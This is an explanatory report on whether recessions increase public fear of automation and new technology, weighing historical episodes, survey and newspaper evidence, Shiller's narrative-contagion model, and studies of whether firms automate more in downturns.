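# Do economic downturns drive public fear of new technologies?

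## What would it mean for a downturn to cause fear of technology?

Since the early nineteenth century, people in industrial countries have repeatedly feared that machines would take their work. Several of these waves of fear came in hard times, including the 1810s in Britain and the 1930s in the United States. In *Covid-19 Will Only Increase Automation Anxiety*, published in the Financial Times in spring 2020, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey wrote, "Historically, depressions have inflamed automation anxiety. Wars, in contrast, often end them." But fear of automation also grew in the prosperous 1950s and 1960s, so the overlap with hard times is at best partial.

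A downturn causes fear of technology if people would have been less afraid of the same machines in a healthy economy. Nobody can rerun the 1930s without the Depression, so historians and survey researchers have to test such claims indirectly. Their results depend a good deal on which downturns and which fears they count.

### What counts as a downturn

In this report, a downturn is a period of falling output or rising unemployment. An official recession is narrower. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when one began and ended. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee can let an extreme decline on one criterion (depth, spread or length) make up for weaker evidence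 on the others. It therefore counted the 2020 collapse as a recession, although activity peaked in February and reached its low in April.

Two of the committee's practices affect comparisons of fear with recessions. It waits several months before announcing a date, so a recession is not yet officially recognized when it starts. It also dates the end of a recession to the economy's low point, although the economy may take much longer to return to its earlier level. Employment may not grow at all in the meantime, which economists call a jobless recovery. People who are fearful in the year after a recession may therefore still be living through hard times.

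The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job. Under the rules in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, jobless people generally count as unemployed only if they have actively looked for work in the past four weeks and could start now. The rate excludes people who have given up looking, because they are no longer counted in the labour force. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed, including a frightened worker whose employer has just halved their hours. The government has run this monthly survey only since 1940, and economists later estimated the rates for earlier years.

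Consumer sentiment is a survey index of how people judge their own finances and the national economy. The best-known American index comes from the University of Michigan and combines answers to five questions, whose wording appears in the Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Index of Consumer Sentiment*. Interviewers ask whether the family is better or worse off financially than a year ago, and whether it will be better or worse off a year from now. They also ask about business conditions over the next twelve months, whether the next five years will bring good times or "periods of widespread unemployment or depression", and whether now is a good time to buy household goods such as furniture or a refrigerator. None of the questions mentions technology, though someone who expects machines to destroy jobs could easily give a gloomy answer to the five-year question.

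These measures can conflict. The University of Michigan's *Small uptick, consumer views hold negative* (2026) reports a sentiment index of 56.4 in January 2026, down from 71.7 a year before, while the NBER's chronology shows no recession after the one in 2020. Whether the economy was "bad" then depends on which measure is used, and any finding that fear rises in a bad economy may depend on that choice too.

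### What counts as fear of technology

Technology anxiety is measured or reported worry that a new technology will harm people. One kind is job fear, the belief that a technology will destroy one's own job or jobs in general. People also worry about safety, losing control of machines, and what machines do to daily life, and there is no obvious reason for those fears to rise and fall with the unemployment rate.

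In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) distinguish three worries that often get lumped together. The first is that machines will replace workers, raising unemployment and inequality for a time, even if the long-run effects are good. The second is that technology will be dehumanising. In the Industrial Revolution that meant the monotony of factory labour, whereas the modern version is more often a dread of life without any work, as in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952). The third is the opposite concern, that the great age of invention is over and growth will be too slow from now on.

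Mokyr and colleagues remark that such worries "have often appeared at times of flagging economic growth", but some of their examples are no evidence of a fear of machines. Alvin Hansen's 1938 book on stagnation and a 2014 speech by Lawrence Summers are about growth running out, which people naturally write about when growth is weak. Better examples are John Maynard Keynes's essay on the economic future, which began as lectures in 1928 after a dismal decade for Britain, and Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology*, a 1977 book about technology out of control. Still, these are a few chosen titles, with no count of the anxious books from good years for comparison, and *Player Piano* came out in a boom. The fear that progress is over is best kept apart from the other fears, because including it creates a link with downturns almost by definition.

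Job fear corresponds to what economists call technological unemployment, which arises when machines or methods replace workers. The economist Sumner Slichter was using the phrase by 1928 and Keynes made it famous in 1930, but economists have never agreed on what it covers. For *What is Technological Unemployment*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) collected 153 articles containing the phrase from twelve leading economics journals and closely read the 133 that were usable. They found no definition in 85 of them, and the definitions in the other 48 were mostly a few words long. Ninety-five articles didn't indicate how long such unemployment lasts, and 67 didn't indicate whether it affects individuals, a trade or a whole country. Of the 133, 97 stated or implied that technological unemployment is possible and only four denied it, but Küsters and Schneider suspect this consensus may rest on mutual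 misunderstanding.

Because the term is loose, economists can disagree about whether it fits a particular case. Suppose an automatic exchange puts a city's telephone operators out of work, and they all find other jobs within a year. One economist can call this technological unemployment because an occupation lost its work, while another can deny it because the national unemployment rate never moved. Küsters and Schneider propose a fixed core meaning: workers are technologically unemployed if they lose their jobs because of a change in technology or working method and do not find new ones straight away. They would then add words for scale and duration, such as "occupational" or "aggregate", "impermanent" or "permanent".

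The public's fears are seldom so exact. A person who agrees that robots will take jobs may be thinking of layoffs at one warehouse next spring or of everyone losing work permanently. A downturn could plausibly affect the first worry a lot and the second very little.

### Four ways fear and downturns could go together

The boldest claim is that downturns create the fear, and that people hardly mind the steady arrival of new machines until work becomes scarce. If so, fear should begin after the economy turns down, fade as jobs come back, and stay low in prosperous years even when many new machines arrive. In surveys, fear of losing jobs to technology would start low, jump during the downturn, and then return to about where it began, with the largest jump in the places where unemployment rose most. A long period of fear during a boom would be strong evidence against this claim.

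Frey's own history of the American case fits a weaker claim, that a new technology starts the fear and a downturn amplifies it. He dates the debate to a speech that the labour secretary, James J. Davis, gave in 1927, two years before the crash. Panic set in only during the Depression, and it faded only when the country entered the Second World War. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth give a slightly different account in a post for the LSE Business Review, a blog of the London School of Economics. They write that worries about surplus labour had largely disappeared in the late nineteenth century, that the Depression revived them, and that they went away again after growth returned. The accounts differ by only a couple of years, but the difference determines whether the Depression started the fear or amplified it.

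If downturns amplify an existing fear of technology, some fear should be visible in good years, soon after the technology appears. It should grow in bad years and then return to its earlier level, which need not be low. The most worried survey respondents should be those who face both new machines in their own trade and a poor labour market. A downturn should add little fear when no new machines are being introduced or expected.

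A confounder, a third factor that affects both the economy and fear of technology, could also make the two look causally linked. The pandemic, for example, shrank the economy, and Frey expected it to speed up automation too. If fear of robots had risen in 2020, the cause could have been faster automation rather than unemployment.

Joseph Schumpeter went further, arguing in 1939 that innovation itself drives the business cycle, so that "cyclical unemployment is technological unemployment" (quoted in Küsters and Schneider). If he was right, new technology causes both the slump and the fear, and it makes little sense to ask what the slump does on its own.

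If a third factor caused both the downturn and the fear, both would come after it, in either order, and the fear could outlast the recovery if the factor's other effects did. In surveys, the link between local unemployment and fear would shrink or disappear once researchers compared people with equal exposure to that factor, such as workers in towns where factories had installed the same number of robots.

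Downturns and fear of technology may also only coincide. The United States has had a recession about every six years on average since the late 1940s, and a wave of fear can last a decade, so most waves that long will include a recession. If the two only coincide, a wave should be about as likely to begin in a good year as in a bad one, many downturns should pass without any alarm about machines, and surveys should show no consistent relation between fear and the economy across dates, places or people. Several waves that all began at the same point in the business cycle would be evidence against coincidence, but a single wave that matches a slump is not.

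Different waves of fear may have different explanations, and none of the four claims establishes whether the fear is warranted. A downturn might lead people to exaggerate a danger or to notice one that already existed. In *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, Frey (2019) called that year's anxiety "entirely justified", arguing that workers were no longer reaping the gains of progress. American unemployment was very low at the time.

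### What the evidence can and cannot measure

Testing all these predictions requires knowing when people were afraid. The evidence for that comes from expert writing, newspapers and opinion polls, which are very different kinds of sources.

Experts left the longest written record of this fear. Küsters and Schneider tracked how often certain phrases appear in the English-language books that Google has scanned, and found that "technological unemployment" came into frequent use in the 1920s and the Depression. Experts' journal articles on the subject are concentrated in the 1930s and continue in smaller numbers into the 1950s, with small increases in the 1960s and 1970s and again after 2010. At first glance, this timing seems to match economic downturns.

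The tone of the articles fits less well. Küsters and Schneider ran the sentences that contain the phrase through a language model that scores text from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. Sentences from the 1930s scored −0.165, but those from the prosperous 1950s were slightly more negative at −0.189, and those from the 1970s, a decade of oil shocks and a severe recession, were comparatively positive. These scores are weak evidence because they come from fewer than two hundred sentences over about a century, most of them neutral. Still, they suggest that how often economists used a phrase is a poor guide to how worried they were.

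Economists' views also don't represent everyone's. Küsters and Schneider considered only the reactions of writers, not those of workers, and the two can differ sharply. Mokyr and colleagues recount that in 1889 the economist David Wells noted apprehension "among the masses" about their chances of employment, but concluded that there was little evidence that machinery had hurt labour. A historian who relied only on economists' conclusions would miss this apprehension in the 1880s.

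Newspapers come closer to the public, but editors choose what to print, and a run of articles about machines may reflect one minister's speech or one strike. Counting articles measures salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds, not their opinion of it. A slump could put machines on the front page without changing anyone's opinion of them. It could also push them off the front page if bank failures took up the space.

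Only polls measure fear of technology across a cross-section of the population. National polls began in the mid-1930s, several years into the Depression, so there are none showing how Americans felt about machines before the crash, and there are no polls from the nineteenth century.

A single poll measures the level of fear, but the rival claims are mostly about changes in fear. Measuring those requires asking the same question in the same words at several dates. The University of Michigan's *Survey Description* describes an especially thorough example of this method, a monthly survey with about 50 core questions and about 1,000 interviews. Because the wording stays the same, it cannot explain a shift in answers larger than sampling error.

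When polls word their questions differently, the effect of the wording can be mistaken for a change in opinion. In *Perspectives from Around the World 144*, a column published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, Frey cites a 2017 Pew Research Center poll in which 85% of American respondents favoured restricting machines to hazardous work. The mention of hazardous work probably increased support, since few people object to sparing humans a dangerous job. A question about banning robots from ordinary warehouses might well find less support. If one pollster asked about hazardous work in a recession and another asked about warehouses in a boom, the difference between the answers would look like an effect of the economy.

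Reverse causation, in which fear of a technology worsens economic confidence, is harder to rule out. When American consumer sentiment fell to a four-month low in September 2026, the economist Dean Baker cited the war in Iran as a reason and added that "undoubtedly many are worried about the impact of AI", according to Xinhua's *U.S. consumer sentiment falls to four-month low* (2026). His remark is an opinion, not a measurement. But if he is even partly right, when sentiment falls as fear of AI rises, the fear could be causing some of the fall.

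The unemployment rate is less prone to this problem, because fear of a machine does not by itself put anyone out of work. Researchers can partly check for it in the sentiment data by counting how many people mention AI unprompted when the Michigan interviewers ask them to explain their views in their own words.

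## Why might a weak economy make people fear machines?

A weak economy could make people more afraid of machines even if the machines stayed the same. Economists and historians have proposed several explanations for how this could happen, though there are also reasons to expect a slump to turn people's worries away from technology. The explanations differ on who should become afraid, when, and of what, so historical records and surveys can help choose between them.

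### Losing a job costs more when jobs are scarce

The simplest explanation is that losing a job is worse in a downturn, because finding another takes longer. A worker who might lose her job to a machine therefore has more reason to worry, even if the chance of losing it hasn't changed.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $1,000 a week and sees a 5% chance that a new sorting machine will eliminate her job this year. (These numbers are invented and leave out unemployment benefits.) In a good labour market, she expects to find similar work within six weeks, so losing her job would cost her $6,000. In a bad one, she expects to search for 26 weeks and lose $26,000. At a 5% chance, her expected loss is $300 in the good market and $1,300 in the bad one. The same machine, with the same chance of replacing her, therefore carries an expected loss more than four times as large when the labour market is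 bad.

The true difference is probably larger. If she has $8,000 in savings, she can get through six weeks without work but not six months, and after a long search she may have to accept lower pay.

If this is how downturns increase fear, the increase should be concentrated among workers who think a machine could replace them. The prospect of a larger loss shouldn't add to the fear of workers who see no chance of being replaced. Fear should also follow people's job-finding expectation (the chance they give themselves of finding new work if they lost their job now) more closely than it follows output. It could then last through a jobless recovery like that of the early 2000s. According to a commentary in Newsday, American employment kept falling for almost two years after that recession officially ended.

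The effect of a downturn on survey answers depends on whether the question is about worry or likelihood. Longer job searches should lead more people to say they are very worried about machines, but they give nobody a reason to think a machine is more likely to replace them. If estimates of that likelihood also rise in a downturn, there is another cause, possibly that firms automate more in recessions.

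The main weakness of this explanation is that many people think their own risk is close to zero. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of the work that humans do now within fifty years, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist. The prospect of longer unemployment should therefore add little to most workers' fear of machines.

Some evidence suggests that people's job worries follow the market for their own kind of work. According to Newsday, the technology slump of the early 2000s was the only sustained period before the present one when college graduates were the Americans most worried about losing their jobs. But the survey question behind this finding covers losing a job for any reason, so it is only indirect evidence about fear of machines.

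### People look for a cause of unemployment

When factories close, people want to know why. A new machine is easier to see than the usual causes of a recession, such as tight credit or a fall in spending. People who had barely noticed the machine may start to blame it for layoffs it had little to do with.

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize, writes in *Narrative Economics* (2019) that the hardships of a temporary recession "are mistaken for the job-destroying effects of the machines", as quoted in Machine Learning Times. In 1933, even Albert Einstein attributed the Great Depression to technical improvement, according to a review of Shiller's book in Prospect.

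Shiller gave another example in a June 2026 New York Times essay, which Roytburg (2026) summarises in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*. American journalists called the 1957–58 downturn the "Automation Recession" and blamed it on factory machines, but later accounts treated it as an ordinary cyclical dip.

If people fear machines because they want an explanation for unemployment, that fear should begin once unemployment is visible, which may be years after the machines arrived. It should also spread far beyond the workers at risk, because even pensioners can blame machines for their neighbours' job losses. It should be weaker when a recession has another obvious cause, such as a banking collapse or a pandemic.

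All of Shiller's examples are slumps in which people did blame machines, so they establish that it happens but not how often.

### Hard times may help stories about machines to spread

Most people get their explanations of unemployment from newspapers, union leaders, economists and each other. Shiller (2017) proposed treating the spread of economic stories as an epidemic, using Kermack and McKendrick's 1927 model of disease.

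The model divides a population of N people into three groups. S is the number who have not yet caught the story, I is the number who believe it and pass it on, and R is the number who have lost interest. The groups change over time as follows:

dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

Here c is the contagion rate, or how easily a believer convinces someone new, and r is the rate at which believers lose interest. The story spreads only while cS is greater than r, meaning that believers win people over faster than they drop out. Eventually too few people are left to convince, and the number of believers falls even if c and r never change.

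Shiller shows that the story's total reach depends on the ratio of c to r. When a story is barely able to spread, a small change in that ratio greatly changes how many people it reaches. In an invented town of 100 people, with one believer at the start and r set at 0.05, fewer than five people ever believe the story if c is 0.0004, but about 65 do if c doubles to 0.0008.

A downturn could plausibly make people fear machines, because someone who has just seen layoffs may find a story about machines destroying jobs more convincing and more worth repeating. Similarly, Shiller suggests that stories of business failure spread easily during the Depression because so many people were out of work.

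Shiller points out that, in the model, a slight change in contagion can set off an epidemic that the public notices only much later, when its cause is hard to identify. The epidemic can then end by itself, so if fear of machines faded as jobs returned, historians cannot assume that the jobs ended the fear. But the model's timing is so flexible that it can fit almost any wave of fear, which makes it a poor guide to what caused a particular one. Shiller acknowledges "serious issues of inferring causality", because some stories change what people do and others merely report it.

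The trend in Shiller's newspaper counts depends heavily on the phrase he chose. For Business Insider, he charted the share of newspaper articles since 1900 that contained "technological unemployment" or "artificial intelligence". Use of "technological unemployment" began to climb in 1929, which fits the idea that hard times spread such stories. "Artificial intelligence" rose far higher, at a time when American unemployment was near a 50-year low, though Shiller remarked that the surge "still hasn't scared people so much so far". The two phrases aren't really comparable, since an article on artificial intelligence may be about a new phone or a share price. Still, the chart shows that newspapers can cover a technology very heavily during a boom.

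Unions are another possible source of alarm, but the US Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1983, soon after a severe recession, that they most commonly accepted new technology willingly. Where unions opposed it, their opposition tended to disappear once leaders believed that members would not be harmed or would be compensated. An employer that is already laying people off cannot easily promise to move displaced workers to another department. A downturn could therefore make unions more vocal about machines without changing their opinion of them.

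### Jobs can be scarce in good years too

Aaron Benanav, a historian and social theorist, puts less weight on recessions. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he argues that theories of mass automation return whenever economies persistently fail to create enough jobs. He agrees with automation theorists that demand for labour is too low, but he blames slow economic growth. He says that excess manufacturing capacity worldwide has discouraged firms from investing and expanding since the 1970s, and that no other sector has replaced manufacturing as a source of rapid growth.

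People could confuse slow growth with automation because employment in an industry grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of output per worker. If output per worker rises by 2% a year and total output grows by 4%, the industry adds about 2% more workers each year. If output growth falls to 1%, it loses about 1% of its workers each year, even though its machines are improving no faster than before. The workers who leave may well blame machines. Benanav's main evidence against the automation theorists is that productivity growth has been slow in recent decades, whereas a real surge of automation should have sped it up.

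If he is right, fear should follow long periods of insecure work and weak hiring more closely than it follows recessions. A short, sharp recession would have little effect, and a recovery that brought mostly poor jobs would leave the fear in place. That could help explain why Frey still found anxiety about automation justified in 2019, when American unemployment was very low. In this account, slow growth is a confounder because it both weakens the job market and makes theories of automation attractive.

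The United States in the 1950s and 1960s is a difficult case for Benanav's argument, because fear of automation grew despite fast economic growth. His argument is also mainly about theorists, not the wider public.

### The blame may fall on foreigners instead

People can also blame job losses on imports and immigrants. In *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, the political scientist Diana Mutz (2021) found that, as of 2018, Americans attributed the loss of manufacturing jobs mainly to trade. She also ran two experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, in which she varied whether trade or automation was responsible for lost jobs.

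The explanation given for the job loss changed how much participants supported international trade, how negatively they felt about the loss, and whether they thought tariffs could bring manufacturing jobs back. Among white Americans, even one job lost to trade heightened a sense of national superiority. The same layoff can therefore have quite different political effects depending on which explanation people hear first.

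Workers threatened by machines may even turn against foreigners. The 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, asked people to describe their work in their own words, and 2,652 gave enough detail to be matched to specific occupations. Frey and his Oxford colleague Michael Osborne had estimated how easily computers could take over each occupation. Workers in the more easily automated occupations were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration. The relationship held among people who had similar education, income, party loyalty and nationalism, and whose industries faced similar import competition.

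There was no clear relationship with views on offshoring, perhaps because 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it. The results for trade and immigration also held among workers whom imports barely affect, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, which makes it less likely that the workers were simply responding to foreign competition. People in automatable jobs may still differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

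The same survey asked what the most important problem facing the country was. Three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology, which shows that machines were far from most people's minds in 2016, even though politicians talked constantly that year about lost factory jobs. Unemployment was fairly low at the time, so the survey doesn't test what happens in a slump.

A rise in unemployment should increase fear of machines only to the extent that machines seem a better explanation for job losses than foreigners do. If so, at the same unemployment rate, people should fear machines more when imports and immigration are low or get little attention.

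### Money worries may crowd out other worries or add to them

A downturn could also make people less worried about technology. Under an idea psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", people can only worry so much, so a new and pressing concern displaces older ones. Elke Weber applied this idea to climate change, and most of the relevant research is about climate.

The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen studied American states around the time of the Great Recession of 2007–2009. In *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011), they found that when a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, people in states where unemployment had risen were also less likely to think global warming was happening.

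In *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (2012), the political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued that the recession explained the fall in concern about climate change after 2008 better than partisan politics, media coverage or the weather did. They used more than thirty years of American opinion data and evidence from Europe. They expected concern to recover when the labour market did.

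A finite pool of worry doesn't explain some of these results. It would lead people to think about climate change less often, but would give them no reason to stop believing in it. Yet *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes towards anthropogenic climate change* (Benegal, 2018) found that exposure to economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny it. People short of money may deny climate change because its solutions are expensive. If so, the climate findings are a poor guide to fear of machines, since someone who fears for her job has no similar motive to deny that machines threaten it.

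Later studies that followed the same people over time found much weaker effects, or none. Repeated interviews with 1,043 Americans showed little sign that economic changes had shifted their views on climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the pandemic had shut down much of the economy (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021). They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Following individuals is a better method than comparing states, which can differ in many other ways. But the pandemic was an unusual downturn, in which the British government paid much of the wages of millions of workers who might otherwise have lost their jobs.

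An Austrian survey from May 2020 suggests that the relationship may not run in one direction. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice for the environment* reports that the people least willing to make sacrifices for the environment were those who were very worried about the pandemic's economic effects and those who were not worried at all. But the survey measured willingness to sacrifice, and people can become less willing to make sacrifices to address a problem without worrying about it any less. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of the sources of stress among young people, describes the evidence for the idea that people have a finite pool of worry as mixed.

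The rival hypothesis is that alarm about one threat makes people more alarmed about others, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) calls affect generalization. Shiller's 2017 address gives an example from surveys of institutional investors and wealthy Americans, which he analysed with William Goetzmann and Dasol Kim. Respondents thought a stock market crash was more likely if there had been an earthquake within 30 miles of them in the previous 30 days. If layoffs affect people as earthquakes do, a recession could make them more nervous about technologies that have little to do with their own unemployment, such as driverless cars or surveillance cameras, though one finding about investors is weak evidence for this.

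Of these mechanisms, only affect generalization predicts that a downturn will increase every kind of technology anxiety. The others (scarce jobs, the search for someone or something to blame, contagious stories about unemployment and the chronic shortage of work that Benanav describes) give people reasons to fear for their jobs, but no reason to worry more about privacy, safety or losing control of machines.

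If people have a finite pool of worry, money troubles in a slump would reduce their other fears about technology. The fear of losing work to machines might not shrink, because it is itself a worry about money. A recession could then increase one kind of fear and reduce another. A pollster who asked only whether technology does more harm than good might find no change and wrongly conclude that the economy had no effect.

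General hostility to technology can stay low in a weak economy. In 2011, when American unemployment was still around 9%, only 6.9% of American respondents to the World Values Survey thought that more emphasis on developing technology would be a bad thing, though the recession may have affected that figure.

### Fear of machines can weaken the economy

Shiller also thinks that fear of machines can weaken the economy. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that AI could lower employment, but that he did not necessarily blame the technology. Fox Business quotes him in *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy* as saying, "I worry about the potency of the fear it is generating."

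Someone who expects to lose her job to a machine puts off buying a car and saves the money. If many people do this, car dealers and manufacturers sell less and lay off workers, and the layoffs seem to confirm the fear. If a fifth of households, who normally spend the average amount, cut their spending by just 5%, total household spending falls by 1% even before anyone is laid off.

There is reasonable evidence that stories can change spending. Shiller cites research that found spending rose more in cities where more people could hear a radio address President Franklin Roosevelt gave in 1935. He also points out that only about 2% of American households owned stock in 1929, too few for their losses to explain the Depression. He thinks a collapse in spending by people suddenly unsure of their future income did more damage.

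Neither example shows that fear of machines was responsible. Roosevelt meant his address to reassure people, and in 1929 they had many other reasons to be unsure of their income. Shiller's own 2017 account of the Depression covered the stock market crash, shoppers waiting for lower prices, fear of Communism and alarming news from Europe and Asia, but not fear of machines. He later told Business Insider that talk of technological unemployment had been an important factor in worsening the Depression.

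His case about the Great Recession is even weaker. In the 2017 address he wrote that widespread fears of long-term job insecurity from advancing technology had set the stage for it, and he listed the arrival of Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and the iPhone between 2004 and 2007. These were prominent business stories, but many people were presumably pleased with their new phones, and he cited no survey showing that the new products made people afraid for their jobs.

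Following individual households would be a better test than comparing national figures. If fear of machines weakens the economy, people who expect a machine to replace them should cut their spending before unemployment rises, and by more than people with similar jobs and incomes who feel safe. If downturns produce the fear, most of it should appear after layoffs begin. Shiller's argument allows for both, with unemployment feeding the fear and the fear then reducing spending further. In that case, national figures would show fear and unemployment rising together, with little indication of which started the other.

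## Do firms really replace more workers with machines in recessions?

People who fear machines more during a slump may be right to. If firms replace workers with machines mostly when business is bad, workers are more likely to lose their jobs to machines in a recession than in a boom. The theoretical case for this pattern is good, and American employment data partly support it, but data from other rich countries mostly don't.

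### Why a firm might automate in a slump

Installing new machinery often means stopping production, which costs more when a firm has plenty of orders. Suppose a factory could replace its packers with a machine that would save $300,000 more than it costs over its lifetime, but installing it would halt production for four weeks. In a boom the factory earns $100,000 a week, so the halt would cost $400,000 and the owner keeps the packers. In a slump it earns only $30,000 a week, so the halt would cost $120,000 and the owner buys the machine.

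Layoffs also become easier to justify in a recession. In good times, a firm that dismisses experienced workers loses people who know how it operates, and may damage its reputation with future recruits. In a deep slump, the firm may have no work for them anyway, and once they have left, it can choose between rehiring and automating. Managers also have more time to look for savings when they are no longer struggling to keep up with orders.

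The least productive firms are the most likely to close in a slump. If competitors with newer equipment take over their customers, machines have in effect replaced workers, even though no firm replaced its own staff with machines. This idea goes back to Schumpeter. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, review all these arguments and acknowledge that their evidence cannot determine which is right.

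A slump also gives firms reasons not to automate. Sales are low, loans may be hard to get, and a labour-saving machine is worth less when there is little to produce. Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour argued in 1994 that firms may respond to falling demand by adopting less new technology, which would protect some existing jobs, though they concluded that recessions still destroy more jobs overall. Firms do invest less in bad years, and *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) found that this is true even of computers and communications equipment, both in the United States and across rich countries generally.

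But a firm can install a machine in one year and dismiss the workers it replaces in a later one. An insurer might buy claims software in a boom, keep its clerks while business is growing, and let them go when sales fall. The job losses would then come in recessions even though firms installed most of the machines in good years.

### American routine jobs disappear in downturns

Most research on this question concerns routine jobs, which consist largely of tasks that follow a fixed procedure. A firm can hand such tasks to a machine, or to cheaper workers abroad, more easily than tasks that require judgement. Economists distinguish routine office work, such as clerical, administrative and many sales jobs, from routine manual work, such as operating machines on a production line.

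Routine jobs have made up a shrinking share of American employment for decades. Jaimovich and Siu (2020) found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that essentially all of the employment loss in these occupations happened during downturns. They also found that routine occupations account for the jobless recoveries that followed recent recessions. Before 1990, American employment typically grew by a little over 5% in the two years after a recession's low point. In recoveries since then, two-year growth has been just under 1%, according to figures that Graetz and Michaels cite.

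The timing of the losses is weak evidence by itself, because factories lay people off in every slump whether or not they are automating. The jobs also didn't return when output did, which is stronger evidence, but employment figures don't show whether a job was lost to a robot or to a factory in China.

If Jaimovich and Siu are right, machines displace workers in bursts. A clerk might see no colleagues replaced for years, then a dozen within months. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, a summary of an early version of Hershbein and Kahn's research, points out that such bursts make adjustment harder because many people's skills lose value at once. Bursts would also make displacement much easier to notice.

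### Job advertisements in Detroit and Pittsburgh

Hershbein and Kahn looked for more direct evidence that firms had changed how they produce. They examined nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 American metropolitan areas. They reasoned that if firms had automated routine tasks, they would advertise for more of the skills needed to work alongside computers.

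The two economists then compared areas that the Great Recession hit hard with areas that it hit lightly. They predicted each area's job losses from its mix of industries before the recession and how those industries fared nationwide. Local unemployment would have been an unreliable measure because automation might itself have caused some of it. Hard-hit areas were those at the 90th percentile of predicted losses, and lightly hit areas were those at the 10th.

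Between 2007 and 2010, the share of job advertisements that required a particular level of education rose by 5.4 percentage points more in hard-hit areas than in lightly hit ones. The gap was 5.0 points for work experience, and about 2 points each for computer skills and for cognitive skills such as research and problem-solving. Most of these gaps remained in 2015, including 4.1 points for education.

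The recession hit Detroit hard and Pittsburgh lightly. In 2007, about a third of job advertisements in each city had an education requirement. By 2010, that share had risen by nearly 10 percentage points more in Detroit than in Pittsburgh. Unemployment later returned to its pre-recession level in both cities, but Detroit's employers continued to ask for more education.

Between 2006 and 2012, employers in hard-hit areas also added about 1.5 more PCs per pre-recession employee than employers in lightly hit areas did. A few extreme values partly explain why the difference is so large, but Hershbein and Kahn found a similar, smaller effect without them. By 2014 the difference was no longer statistically significant. In hard-hit areas, skill requirements rose 30% to 50% more at firms that invested heavily than at firms that invested little, which links the new requirements to new equipment.

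In hard-hit areas, layoffs rose sharply among routine manual workers, and employment in their occupations stayed low. Routine office workers faced only slightly more layoffs, and their occupations lost no more jobs than others did. Employers instead asked for more skills in these office jobs and paid relatively better. A salesperson who had mostly talked to clients, for instance, might now also have to analyse customer data, and one who can't may not keep the job.

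Employers may also have raised their requirements because so many people were looking for work that they could ask for a degree and still expect graduates to apply. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, in *Upskilling*, tested this using the withdrawal of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which sent more job seekers into some places and occupations than others for reasons unrelated to technology. They estimate that the larger number of job seekers explains roughly 30% of the national rise in skill requirements between 2007 and 2010. Their companion study, *Downskilling*, found that employers reversed much of the recession's increase in education and experience requirements as workers became harder to find.

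Hershbein and Kahn reply that this reversal relies heavily on a small dip in 2012, and that requirements stayed high in later years. Their results also held when they accounted for the local supply of educated workers. Data covering more years favour them, though not decisively. In 2015 the employment rate of people without any college education in hard-hit areas, relative to lightly hit ones, was still about a percentage point below its pre-recession level. Hershbein and Kahn suggest that new technology had made these people's skills obsolete. The gap could also mean that the local job market was still weak and employers could still be choosy.

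Their comparison also leaves much of the national change unexplained. The share of job advertisements with an education requirement rose from 34% in 2007 to an average of 57% in 2010–2015. The gap between hard-hit and lightly hit areas was about 5 points, which is fairly small compared with that 23-point increase. The recession may have contributed to the rest of the increase, but so may long-running trends and changes in which firms advertised online.

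### The pattern is missing in other countries

If technology were enough to turn recessions into lasting losses of routine jobs, those losses should have appeared in many rich countries, since firms in places like Germany and Japan also have computers and robots. Graetz and Michaels tested this with data on 71 recessions in 17 developed countries, including the United States, between 1970 and 2011. They divided each economy into 28 industries, scored each industry by how routine its work was, and compared recoveries before and after 1985, roughly when computers began to spread quickly.

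Recoveries in these countries did weaken after 1985, but mainly in output. Before 1985, GDP growth in the first year after a recession was 1.7 percentage points lower than in an ordinary year of expansion. After 1985, it was 2.8 points lower. The shortfall in hours worked barely changed, from about 2.0 points to 2.2.

The industry results show a clearer difference between the United States and the other countries. Graetz and Michaels estimated how much more the first year of recovery weakened after 1985 in an industry with clearly more routine work than average (by one standard deviation). In the United States, growth in hours worked fell by an extra 2 percentage points in such an industry. Across all 17 countries, the extra fall was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Industries where robots could more easily do the work also fared no worse in recent recoveries. The main exception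 was industries with a lot of computer equipment, which added jobs more slowly in the first year after recent recessions, though not in the second.

Across the whole group of countries, routine industries did lose more work than others during the recessions themselves. But they had also done so in recessions before 1985, and their output fell more too, so weak demand may be the reason. A German machine operator could reasonably have felt less secure than a teacher in a recession even if robots played no part.

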